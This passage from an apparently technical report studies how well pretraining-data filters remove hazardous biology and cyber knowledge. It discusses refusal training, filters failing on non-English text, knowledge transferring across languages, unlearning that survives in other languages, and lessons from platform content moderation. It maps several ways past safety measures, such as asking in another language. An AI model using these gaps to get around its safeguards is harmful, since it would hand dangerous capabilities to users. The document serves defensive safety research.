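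The aim is to make a model refuse hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones on the same subject. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the method cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. The average score on MMLU's biology, virology and non-science questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training, with the same data except for the marked answers, cut WMDP accuracy to 1.9% but also cut the MMLU average to 47.9%. The model with ordinary training refused 97 of the 166 virology questions, compared with 33 for the model with the marker.

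To find out why, the team varied the share of marked answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing harmless ones. The correlation was 0.54, so other things mattered too. Lee and colleagues propose that a model which knows what it would answer can base its refusal on that answer, while a model that doesn't must rely on the subject alone.

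Rathi and Radford's results seem to suggest the opposite. When they taught models to refuse health questions, the one trained with medical words replaced by placeholders refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. But a model that has never learned medicine can easily tell medical questions from others, because they are full of unfamiliar words. Their filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, a distinction closer to the kind Lee and colleagues wanted. A model trained on data with a subject filtered out can probably learn to refuse the whole subject, but not to refuse only its dangerous part.

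Token Inoculation doesn't solve the labelling problem. It scores each sentence by whether its wording is closer to a set of keywords about manipulating organisms or to a set about clinical medicine, and it marked 40.5% of the sentences in the WMDP papers. One published example of a marked sentence explains which immune cells control cells infected with Epstein-Barr virus, which is ordinary immunology. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the keyword scoring could be more accurate. Token Inoculation also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so it doesn't protect open-weight models unless a developer combines it with something else.

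### Dangerous help outside the expected subject

A filter that has learned a subject also misses dangerous material in texts about other subjects. A recent example comes from cybersecurity. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before a planned release of the weights (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning environments, but wanted to keep the model's general programming skill.

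The filtered model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, lower than the 90.5% scored by a version without these measures but higher than the previous model. Some cybersecurity text may have got past the filter, and how much that contributed can't be determined from the published scores. But much of what the test requires is the ability to read code closely and work out why it fails, which a model can learn from ordinary programming material. Removing that material as well would defeat the purpose of the model.

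Models can also learn a subject from short passages inside unrelated documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English pages that quoted a sentence or two of it. They also point out that some texts improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, which is what their classifier looks for. Similarly, fine-tuning the protein models on measurements of non-viral proteins improved their predictions about viruses. Labellers who judge documents by topic will mark all such texts as harmless, and a classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will keep every one.

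A broader filter doesn't fix this. If the guild deleted every web page about magic, the patent for a folding cabinet would still be in the corpus.

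## Text in languages the filter was not built for

A filter built from English examples can also misjudge a document because of its language. Most public work on hazard filters avoids this problem by staying in English. O'Brien and colleagues filtered English web pages with a classifier trained only on English text, but their data still contained some French, and the filter mistakenly deleted French translations. Many of the practice tasks in their annealing data are translation exercises, which they name as a possible cause of such mistakes.

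They didn't test this explanation, but the low threshold makes it plausible. An encoder scores any text, but the score means little if the text is unlike the encoder's training data. At a threshold of 0.0105, an uninformative score of 0.05 is enough to delete a document, while at 0.5 the same document would stay. A strict filter may therefore delete foreign-language text regardless of topic, and a lenient one may keep it. The two-stage version of this filter uses an English blocklist, so most hazardous pages in French or Korean would never reach the classifier.

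### How each tool fails outside English

An English blocklist can't match words in another script, and translating the list solves only part of the problem. Russian nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a list with only the dictionary form of "mirror", *zerkalo*, misses *zerkala*, *zerkalu*, *zerkalom* and *zerkale*, and those are just the singular forms. Spelling varies too. To find one fact in a Persian corpus, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) searched for two Persian forms of "Einstein" and five of "physics" (*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*). An illusion may also have a local name that isn't a translation of the English one. Scientific papers are easier in one respect, because authors in many languages give the names of organisms in Latin. An English list should therefore do better on a Russian journal article than on a Russian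 forum.

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an audit of web text, offers a rough measurement of how well word lists work across languages. Volunteers read samples from several multilingual collections, including mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, which leaves out pages with listed bad words, and OSCAR, which has no such filter. With languages weighted by their amount of text, pornographic sentences made up 0.08% of mC4 and 1.63% of OSCAR. With every language counted equally, the figures were much closer, at 0.36% and 0.48%. We would expect this pattern if the word lists worked well in the largest languages and poorly in most others. But the volunteers read only about 100 lines per language, and the two samples covered different languages, so a handful of sentences could account for the pattern.

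A classifier's scores depend on both the seeds and the languages in its encoder's original training data. Even with a multilingual encoder, a classifier may do badly in other languages if the seeds are all in English. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a safety classifier can score well in English and much worse in other languages because it was never trained to distinguish harmful from harmless text in those languages.

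Model graders should work better, at least in widely used languages. Judging a document against a rubric is closer to reasoning than to recalling facts, and recent models reason almost as well in many languages as they do in English. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a score that equals 1 when a model does as well in other languages as in the original language. On conceptual questions in 28 languages besides English, the median score rose from 0.75 for older models to 0.93 for newer ones.

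A grader probably can't apply a rubric reliably in a language it can't recognise, which is a risk for languages with little text online. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to identify the language of short texts. Its F1 score was 91.8% on 76 widely supported languages but 66.6% on a set of African languages. GlotLID, a much smaller tool built for the task, scored 93.5% and 90.6%.

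*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade the safety of chatbot answers in ten languages. GPT-5.2's agreement with human evaluators (κ) averaged 0.96 in English and was between 0.80 and 0.83 over all ten languages. The evaluators relied on Google Translate for several of the languages, so some of the disagreement may come from their errors.

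### Mistakes about which language a text is in

To treat languages separately, a developer must first identify the language of each document, and the software for this makes many mistakes. Kreutzer and colleagues checked samples from 205 single-language collections and found that 15 had no correct sentences. In the mC4 languages they audited, an average of 16% of sentences were in the wrong language, though this falls to 2.3% when larger languages count for more.

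Language identification errors affect small languages most because these languages make up so little of the corpus. Suppose a tool mistakes one English page in a thousand for a language that has only 500 pages in the corpus. If the corpus has a million English pages, the tool would mislabel 1,000 of them, and two thirds of the pages labelled as the small language would be in English.

Later tools still have trouble with web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had native speakers label lines from web pages in 109 languages, then tested eight tools on the languages each one covers. Average F1 scores ranged from 43.5% to 79.3%. GlotLID scored 68.6%, compared with 96.5% on clean, professionally translated sentences. Even the web scores may be too high, because the team used existing tools to find pages to label, so pages that no tool recognised were unlikely to be included.

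In a hazard filter, a wrong language label can send a page to a classifier that can't score it properly, or cause the filter to apply the wrong threshold. Such errors also let non-English pages into a corpus that the developer believes to be English, and an English test set won't show how the filter handles them.

### The nearest measurements

No published test seems to have measured how a hazardous-knowledge data filter performs across languages. The closest evidence comes from classifiers and models that handle conversations.

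The smaller HaloGuard model had an F1 score of 86.1% on a multilingual test made by translating English safety prompts, compared with an average of 90.9% on seven other public tests. The gap is only a rough guide because the tests use different prompts and average F1 differently. An average over many languages can also be high even if the score in one of them is very low. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests how well models apply written safety policies in African languages, found that every family of models did best in English, where an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 98.6% and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 97.3%. *UbuntuGuard* calls such English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to languages with less training text.

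Safety doesn't always get worse outside English. The ten-language study by Zhang and colleagues covered 61 configurations of chat models, and 22 of them gave unsafe answers most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. These results concern refusals, which depend on a model's willingness to help as well as its ability to recognise danger, so they are weak evidence about how a classifier would score documents. The prompts that became unexpectedly hard to handle in another language tended to concern physical harms, including theft and weapons, which is more worrying for a weapons filter.

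Some developers of multilingual models test the finished model instead of the filter. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a Swiss open-weight model, explains that refusals aren't enough for an open release, so the developers must rely on the model being unable to give harmful answers because of gaps in its training data. In spot checks in several languages, the model gave only generic warnings when testers asked for help relevant to weapons. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers the next version, describes manual checks in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and a Swiss government laboratory had early access to test for CBRN abilities. Checks like these can reveal that a model has learned something dangerous, but a reassuring result is harder to interpret because the model may be too weak to answer.

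According to a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, testing only in English may understate what a model can provide, because some of the relevant technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. The brief adds that it is unclear whether safety failures outside English come from the models, the classifiers around them or both.

### What a language gap does to recall

Suppose that 10% of the hazardous texts in a corpus are not in English, and that a filter has a recall of 98% on English texts and 40% on the others. Its overall recall is

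$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.922$$

or 92.2%. The share of hazardous texts that it misses rises from 2% to 7.8%, almost four times what an English test would suggest. Out of 1,000 hazardous documents, the filter misses 18 of the 900 in English and 60 of the 100 in other languages. Even perfect recall in English would leave those 60 in the corpus, so the developer has more to gain from the small foreign share than from further work on English.

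The 10% and the 40% are invented, and the real figures will differ between corpora. The calculation also treats all misses as equally harmful. The 18 English documents might be scattered over many topics, but a filter that fails in one language could leave in most of the documents on a topic in that language, which would give a model much more to learn from.

### Using in one language what a model learned in another

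A model might use those 60 documents to answer questions in English. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of transfer with 384 questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, each translated into the other eleven. When GPT-4o could answer a question in the original language, it also answered correctly in the other languages 67% of the time. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Pro was 65%, ranging from 23.5% for facts from Portuguese articles when asked in Japanese to 100% for facts from German articles when asked in Indonesian.

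In some of the failures, the model had the knowledge but did not find it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer rate rose from 62% to 70% when Goldman and colleagues told it which language a fact came from, and to 76% when they gave it the title of the original article. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that having a model search its memory in several languages raised its accuracy on the same questions from 38.4% to 50.6%.

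Bajpai and colleagues found no improvement in newer models' transfer of facts between languages, although reasoning had improved. On their scale, facts scored 79.1% between languages with the same script and 61.7% between languages with different scripts. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five reasoning models and found that a shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 or 13 percentage points. After they accounted for script, a shared language family made no significant difference. Giving a model the key name in its original script helped mainly with questions that crossed scripts, so part of the difficulty is matching names. These results suggest that a Spanish document the filter misses is more likely than a Korean one to inform an answer in English.

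All these tests have to assume which languages a model learned a fact in. Oji and colleagues controlled this directly by further training a small English model on Persian text, after removing every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of their 500 test facts. The model answered correctly in Persian 39.9% of the questions it got right in English, compared with 59.7% when it had the full Persian corpus. Because each question had only five possible answers, even a model with no Persian training scored 27.5%, so the real transfer from English was modest.

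Removing only the sentences that stated a fact was not enough. When Oji and colleagues deleted just the sentences that named both the subject and the answer, the figure was 48.9%. They suspect the model inferred the facts from neighbouring sentences. A hazard filter that removes short passages instead of whole documents could have the same problem.

Rare facts transferred worst. On questions about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English data, the model scored close to the model without Persian. It scored 46% to 51% on subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions. Dangerous technical details are rare, so a model might transfer few of them between languages. This is limited evidence, though, because the model had only 572 million parameters and the questions were about things like capitals and places of death.

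Goldman and colleagues left out science questions. Technical writing shares formulas, numbers and Latin names across languages, so technical facts could transfer between languages more easily than a fact such as a poet's birthplace. No study has tested this for rare technical facts.

Poor transfer between languages also gives limited protection, because the model still has the fact in the language it learned it in, and users can ask in that language and have the answer translated. Research on unlearning suggests that removing knowledge in English often leaves it available in other languages. In one experiment in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), a model trained to unlearn facts in English still scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the same facts in Chinese, German, Korean and Russian, where 1 is perfect recall. It scored 0.87 in English, so the method hardly worked there either.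 *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) also found that some facts survived in languages left out of the unlearning, and *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes forgetting across languages as often incomplete and uneven.

### Comparing the remedies

The costs below use the same document length and small-model prices as the earlier estimates for grading.

| Remedy | Cost | Main remaining error |
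|---|---|---|
| Translate documents, then classify them | $24,000 for 40 million documents | Mistranslated technical terms |
| Use a multilingual encoder | Similar to an English encoder of the same size | Poor scores in languages with little training text |
| Translate the seeds | $120 per language for 200,000 seeds | No local names or kinds of document |
| Have native-speaking experts label documents | Scarce specialists in every language | Too few examples of rare hazards |
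| Set a threshold for each language | Little computation, but labelled documents in every language | Hazardous and harmless texts with the same scores |

With an 800-token rubric and label-only output, the same model could grade those 40 million documents in the original language for about $8,000, a third of the cost of translating them. Translation costs more because the model has to write out every document in full. If a model is good enough to translate a language, grading directly is usually the better choice. A small translation model would be cheaper, but probably less reliable on technical text.

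Machine translation works well on short prompts. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), human reviewers checked 100 translated questions from a set about hazardous topics and agreed with about 97% of the translations. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder individual prompts became in another language, although severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases. In a long technical document, a translator has many more chances to get an important term wrong.

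Translating seeds takes much less work because the developer does it once. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a safety dataset translated from English into ten South Asian languages. *CREST* (2025) combines translated examples with a multilingual encoder and trains on 13 languages to cover 100. The HaloGuard team found that the developer has to translate the harmless seeds too. Translated seeds also cover only topics that English-language authors wrote about.

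Labelling documents originally written in each language avoids that limitation. In *Multilingual Data Filtering using Synthetic Data from Large Language Models*, Waldendorf, Haddow and colleagues used a language model's labels to train small filters for several languages, including some that the model doesn't officially support. The filters improved the data for machine translation, which is easier than finding rare hazardous texts.

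The most experience with multilingual classifiers comes from quality filters. Most model-based filters were for English when Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) began the work in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) lists later filters for 17, 20 and more than 100 languages. Training a classifier on more languages doesn't improve filtering in every language. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), a classifier trained on pooled languages worked best for Spanish and Chinese, but a version with additional datasets seemed to do worse on Arabic than no filter. A developer therefore has to check each language separately.

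Those checks need people who know both the language and the subject. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited more than eighty annotators, but only 12.9% of lines had labels from more than one person, and for many languages the team found just one volunteer. Those volunteers only had to identify a language. Biologists who can judge hazardous text in Javanese will be much harder to find, so it makes sense to have them check a few hundred documents that other tools have labelled, including some the filter kept.

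Labeled pages in each language would also let a developer set a separate threshold for each one. Suppose hazardous Korean pages score around 0.004 and harmless ones around 0.0005. A threshold of 0.0105 misses all the hazardous pages, while 0.002 separates the two groups. If both kinds score around 0.004, no threshold will separate them and the classifier needs better training. A developer without labels could remove the same share of text in every language, but this assumes hazardous text is equally common in all of them.

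For the smallest languages, all of these remedies may be impractical, in which case the developer has to either keep the text unfiltered or leave it out. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out that much of the text available in such languages is religious. It therefore probably contains very little hazardous material, and keeping it seems a smaller mistake than deleting it because of meaningless filter scores.

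## What content moderation shows about turning policies into classifiers

Like a developer with a hazard definition, social media companies have a written policy and far more content than people can read, so they need software to apply the policy. They have done this for years, and they publish more about their mistakes than AI developers do. The two fields also share tools. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifiers OpenAI built to moderate its models' text inputs and outputs, and notes that such classifiers could also filter training data, as OpenAI later did for GPT-4o.

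### How short rules became long instructions

A platform can state most of its rules in a sentence or two, and one moderator could apply such a rule by judgement. Thousands of reviewers would reach different decisions about the same post, so platforms add definitions, exceptions and examples. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four platforms' policies. The last column is calculated from their counts.

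| Platform | Length of the policy in words | Share that gives details for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 81% |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 55% |
| X | 9,412 | 67% |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 40% |

The rest of each policy describes the categories and gives reasons for the rules. Bluesky, a smaller social network, doesn't publish its instructions to human moderators, so its share is based on the rules of an outside service that does some of its labelling.

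The extra detail also helps models. Majumdar and colleagues had several of them moderate 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Given only the category descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the enforcement details roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. A grader given only a one-paragraph hazard definition will probably remove too much for the same reason.

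Not every rule affects decisions. When the team asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on another set of posts, each cited only about half of the 177 rules. Some of the others may cover situations that didn't come up in those posts.

The team also tried replacing the rules with examples of earlier decisions. Gemini 3.5 performed about the same with either, with an F1 score of 0.60 for rules and 0.59 for examples, but the examples cost about three times as much to process. A long rulebook may make up for the weakness that Chen and colleagues suspected in short prompts. However, only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, which is too few to detect a modest difference between the two methods.

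### One rule from public text to classifier

Meta's rule on nudity is unusually well documented because the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions on appeal, has published long decisions about it. The public version of the rule prohibits posting uncovered female nipples except in the context of breastfeeding, childbirth, health or protest. The health exception explicitly includes breast cancer awareness and gender confirmation surgery.

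Reviewers work from a longer text. According to the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity*, Meta had at least 18 further internal factors on nipples and these exceptions, some of them in a document called "Known Questions". If the context is unclear and the person appears female, reviewers apply the stricter rule for women. A photograph taken after a mastectomy can count as showing scarring even if the surgical scar isn't visible. The list of exceptions had grown substantially, and the Board expected it to keep growing.

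Each addition presumably settled some reviewer's question, but together they required reviewers to quickly assess a stranger's sex, gender identity, surgical history and scars. The Board called the standard unworkable. Adding detail makes decisions more consistent only while reviewers can observe what the rules depend on. Labellers of hazardous text would have the same trouble with a rule that depended on an author's intentions or a reader's training.

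The case concerned two Instagram posts by a couple raising money for surgery. One photograph showed both of them bare-chested and the other showed one of them, with nipples covered in both. Reviewers repeatedly found that the posts broke no rule, but others later removed them for sexual solicitation rather than nudity. The public rule requires an offer or request for something sexual and a suggestive element. The internal instructions counted a link to a payment site as an offer and a covered female breast as a suggestive pose. Meta told the Board that reviewers sometimes removed harmless posts through an "overly-technical application" of its guidance. This is boundary drift in the labelling rules. If Meta had trained a classifier on those labels, some of the worst examples would have come from the reviewers who followed the instructions most closely.

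In a case from October 2020, the final step, from instructions to classifier, lost all the exceptions to Meta's ban on nudity. A user in Brazil had posted a picture for a breast cancer campaign, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's public rule allowed this. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* describes how a classifier trained to detect nudity in photographs removed the post without human involvement. The classifier was right that the picture contained nudity, but the exception depended on the words "breast cancer", written on the image in Portuguese, which Meta's systems didn't recognise.

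A hazard filter could easily lose an exception for safety guidance in the same way, if its classifier recognises the dangerous subject but not the purpose of the text. Starting in July 2021, Meta addressed the problem by improving its detection of text that indicates a breast cancer context. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that in one 30-day period in 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human review that the system would previously have removed. The classifier detected when the exception might apply, and human reviewers decided whether it did.

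### How OpenAI built its moderation system

OpenAI's system started from five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Markov and colleagues divided the first three by severity and defined permitted subcategories. Sexual content, for example, has three forbidden levels and a permitted one that includes medical and educational material. Hate has permitted subcategories for neutral mentions of a group and for quoting hateful speech in order to comment on it. Labellers can assign hard negatives to these permitted subcategories, and the team found that subcategories could greatly reduce disagreement. The classifier predicts eight labels, one for each broad category and one for each of the three most severe subcategories.

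Outside annotators labelled the texts by following written instructions, an approach called prescriptive annotation, and OpenAI's own auditors checked their labels. In regular calibration sessions, the team discussed ambiguous texts and those on which annotators and auditors disagreed, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

Nearly all the texts were harmless and nearly all the labels agreed, so the auditors learned little from checking random labels. Instead, they drew 20 texts for each category. Annotators had marked ten of these as undesired, and checking them revealed false positives. The current model had given the other ten a probability above 50% of being undesired, and checking them revealed some of what annotators had missed. The auditors used the results to calculate an F1 score for the annotators. This method requires few checks, so someone building a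 hazard filter could copy it with a few experts. However, it misses hazardous texts that both the annotator and the model label harmless, so it probably overestimates recall.

The team also looked for mistakes in labels it had already collected. It split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. Where a model disagreed with a label, the system flagged the text. Auditors checked a random sample of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts. This catches careless errors but not a rule that everyone misread in the same way, because both models learn the same mistake from their half of the data.

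**Finding rare cases.** Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so the team used active learning on live traffic. The current model scored a large random sample of texts. The system then chose some for labelling at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5.

Markov and colleagues tested this procedure over three rounds, choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000 each time. Hateful calls for violence made up 0.03% of randomly chosen texts and 0.67% of those chosen by active learning. At those rates, active learning would find about 13 in a batch of 2,000, while random selection would find at most one. For the other categories, active learning made undesired texts 10 to 21 times as common.

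Labels from live traffic were also much more useful than other data. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on a sample of that traffic. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training data | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 |
| With 69,000 curated synthetic examples added | 0.086 | 0.551 |
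| With 60,000 labelled examples from live traffic added as well | 0.621 | 0.843 |

Part of the last jump may come from having more data, but about as many synthetic examples helped far less in the self-harm category. In a separate trial, adding large amounts of uncurated synthetic text made the classifier worse. For a hazard filter, the equivalent of live traffic is the corpus, so these results are a good reason to label documents drawn from it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their web pages, instead of relying on an existing collection or model-written text.

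Before releasing a new version, the team checked which words drove the classifier's decisions. They deleted words from a training text one at a time until the text's score fell below 0.8, which shortened the average text from 722 characters to 16. The team inferred that about 97% of the remaining fragments were truly unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised. A developer could run the same test on a hazard classifier to see whether it reacts to instructions or to the name of a virus.

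Changing a rule makes some, and sometimes many, of a classifier's training labels wrong. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a test set of 50,000 social media posts in which a policy change alters the labels of 10,000. The paper proposes a system that compares each new post with a library of decided cases and labels it by a vote among the most similar ones, so a moderator can apply a new rule by editing the library.

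Another approach is to train a small model to follow whatever policy it receives. *CoPE* (2025) used policies that contradict one another, so that the same text has different labels under different policies and the model can't succeed by relying on a general sense of what is offensive. Labellers had to reach agreement of at least 0.9 on each policy. Both methods make updating the classifier less work. For a training filter, that may be the smaller part of the work, because the developer must also filter the corpus again and train a new language model.

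### What OpenAI uses now

OpenAI replaced the 2022 classifier in September 2024 with one built on GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text and is still the company's public moderation tool. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same loop of real traffic, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic data that was used for the 2022 classifier. The new classifier has thirteen categories, including separate ones for expressing an intention to self-harm and for giving self-harm instructions. Its AUPRC on public test data ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

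None of the thirteen categories matches a CBRN hazard definition. The nearest covers advice on illegal acts that also refers to violence or to obtaining a weapon, but a technical paper on a dangerous virus may contain no such advice. A developer that filtered training data with the public tool alone would not be enforcing its own policy. OpenAI also warns developers that policies relying on particular scores may need recalibration, because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.

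For its own products, OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner, the internal counterpart of its open policy-reading models. In biology, it classifies only the texts that small, high-recall classifiers have flagged as biology-related. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The company often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns about the risks in actual use, but a training filter has no such trial period.

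### Revising a policy by examining disagreements

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposed using a language model to improve a policy as well as to apply it. Experts write the policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples from the policy alone. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify it. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and can then use the model's labels to train a much smaller classifier. OpenAI said this shortened the cycle from months to hours.

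The main selling point of using GPT-4 was speed. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that OpenAI found the model matched lightly trained people, but well-trained moderators did better in every area tested. If experts revise the policy against the same few examples each time, agreement can rise because the policy now covers those examples. A developer therefore needs new ones to test whether the policy has improved.

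Later tests by other researchers suggest that such loops work when experts decide the disputed cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models label 6,595 utterances from tutoring transcripts using an early set of rules. They collected the cases on which the models disagreed most and compared several ways of using them to revise the rules. They tested each version by measuring how accurately models using it reproduced labels that experts had agreed on.

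| How the rules were revised | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts met weekly for six months | 57.8% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about the disagreements (best version) | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons, and a model rewrote the rules | 64.9% |

The winning method took only a few hours of the experts' time. It may have won partly because a model wrote the final text for other models to use. Experts who meet every week can settle a point in conversation without writing it down. About a third of the labels were still wrong, which would be a poor result for a hazard filter.

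Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without expert labels did worse than leaving the early rules unchanged. He et al. also cite an experiment in which 20 people repeatedly rewrote their prompts without correct answers to check against, and only nine improved their accuracy. This fits Han and Kim's finding that graders can come to agree with one another without agreeing more with human experts. Disagreement between models helps find unclear cases, but someone who knows the subject has to decide them.

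*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested whether models and people find the same texts difficult. The researchers had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers repeat labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students, and recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and the more capable models.

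They conclude that a developer shouldn't assume the model is wrong whenever it differs from a person. That seems right for political texts, which the students could judge as well as anyone. The conclusion is less reliable in virology, where a model and a lay reader might both label a dangerous passage harmless because neither recognises what it makes possible.

### Measuring what moderation misses and wrongly removes

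Platforms estimate how much they miss by having reviewers label a sample of what users saw. The share that breaks a rule is called prevalence. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08%, down from 0.10% to 0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% to 0.20% over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events.

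Prevalence measures how much violating content users still see after moderation, so it isn't the same as recall, the share of violations that moderation catches. If 0.08% of views are still of content that breaks a rule, moderation might have prevented half of the violations that users would otherwise have seen, or 99% of them. Prevalence can also rise without the tools getting any worse, as the violence figures show. But for a training filter, the text it misses matters a great deal, because the model learns from it.

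The measurement also depends on the people who label the sample. In late 2025, Meta reported higher prevalence in several categories. It attributed this largely to better reviewer training and workflow changes that affected how samples were labelled, according to a passage quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. The figures alone would have suggested that the platform had got worse. Future figures may also be hard to compare with earlier ones, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI tools will help measure prevalence in the next reports. If similar models both enforce the rules and label the sample, they may overlook the same posts.

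Outsiders can occasionally run their own check. Majumdar and colleagues labelled their random Bluesky posts by hand and judged 2.7% unsafe, while the platform had labelled only 0.6%. Bluesky had therefore caught at most 22% of the unsafe posts, and the team estimates its recall at 12%. The researchers also took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that closely resembled posts it had. Of these, 34.6% were unsafe, about thirteen times the rate in the random sample. Searching for posts similar to known violations is an efficient way to find missed ones, but it can't show how many there are in total.

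Meta now publishes the precision of its content removals, which averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The company also reports how often users appeal and how much content it restores.

Appeals regularly reveal false positives without anyone having to search for them, but they are not a representative sample. Some people don't appeal, and the reviewer of an appeal can repeat the original mistake. Meta also restores some content because circumstances have changed, not because the removal was wrong. The Brazilian user appealed, but Meta recognised its error only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board recommended that Meta also continuously check a representative sample of automated removals.

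### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer that deletes a web page from its training data doesn't notify the author, and the page stays online, so nobody has a reason to complain. Users of the finished model may notice that it knows little about some branch of immunology, but they can't tell whether a filter caused the gap or the model never learned the subject well, let alone trace the gap to particular documents. Users of a platform report posts that offend or frighten them, but a hazardous page that a filter misses goes unnoticed until somebody questions the model.

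Moderation errors are also easier to undo than filtering errors, though not completely. Meta restored the breast cancer post in December, after the October campaign had ended, and the Board considered some of the harm irreversible. A developer can correct its filter just as quickly, but the model it has already trained still lacks knowledge from documents the filter wrongly removed and retains anything hazardous it learned from documents the filter missed.

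Hazardous knowledge is probably rarer than most of what platforms look for, which weakens even their best methods. If active learning again made rare texts 22 times as common among those sent for labelling, a batch of 2,000 documents would contain about 44 hazardous ones at a base rate of 0.1%. At a base rate of one in 100,000, most batches would contain none. Labelling the documents would also take specialists. A platform that needs more labels can hire people without a scientific background and train them to recognise nudity or a threat, but few people can judge a virology protocol, and many of them have other work.

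Some differences favour the AI developer. A platform has to judge a constant flow of new posts, some by people trying to get around its rules. A training corpus is fixed, so the developer can score every document, examine the results for weeks and change its decisions before training starts. Most of the writers were not trying to evade a filter. A wrongful deletion also does far less harm to the writer, since it silences nobody. A developer can therefore reasonably accept a precision far below Meta's 91%. But wrongful deletions reduce the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and no appeals process will reveal the loss.

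## Estimating a filter's errors on the real corpus

Platforms estimate what their moderation misses by labelling a random sample of what users saw. An AI developer could sample its corpus the same way, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't, because labelling enough documents would have been too hard. The number of labels needed depends mostly on how rare hazardous documents are.

### Precision when hazardous documents are rare

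To see how the collection affects precision, it helps to rearrange the earlier formula, where $r$ is recall, $f$ the share of harmless documents removed and $b$ the base rate:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

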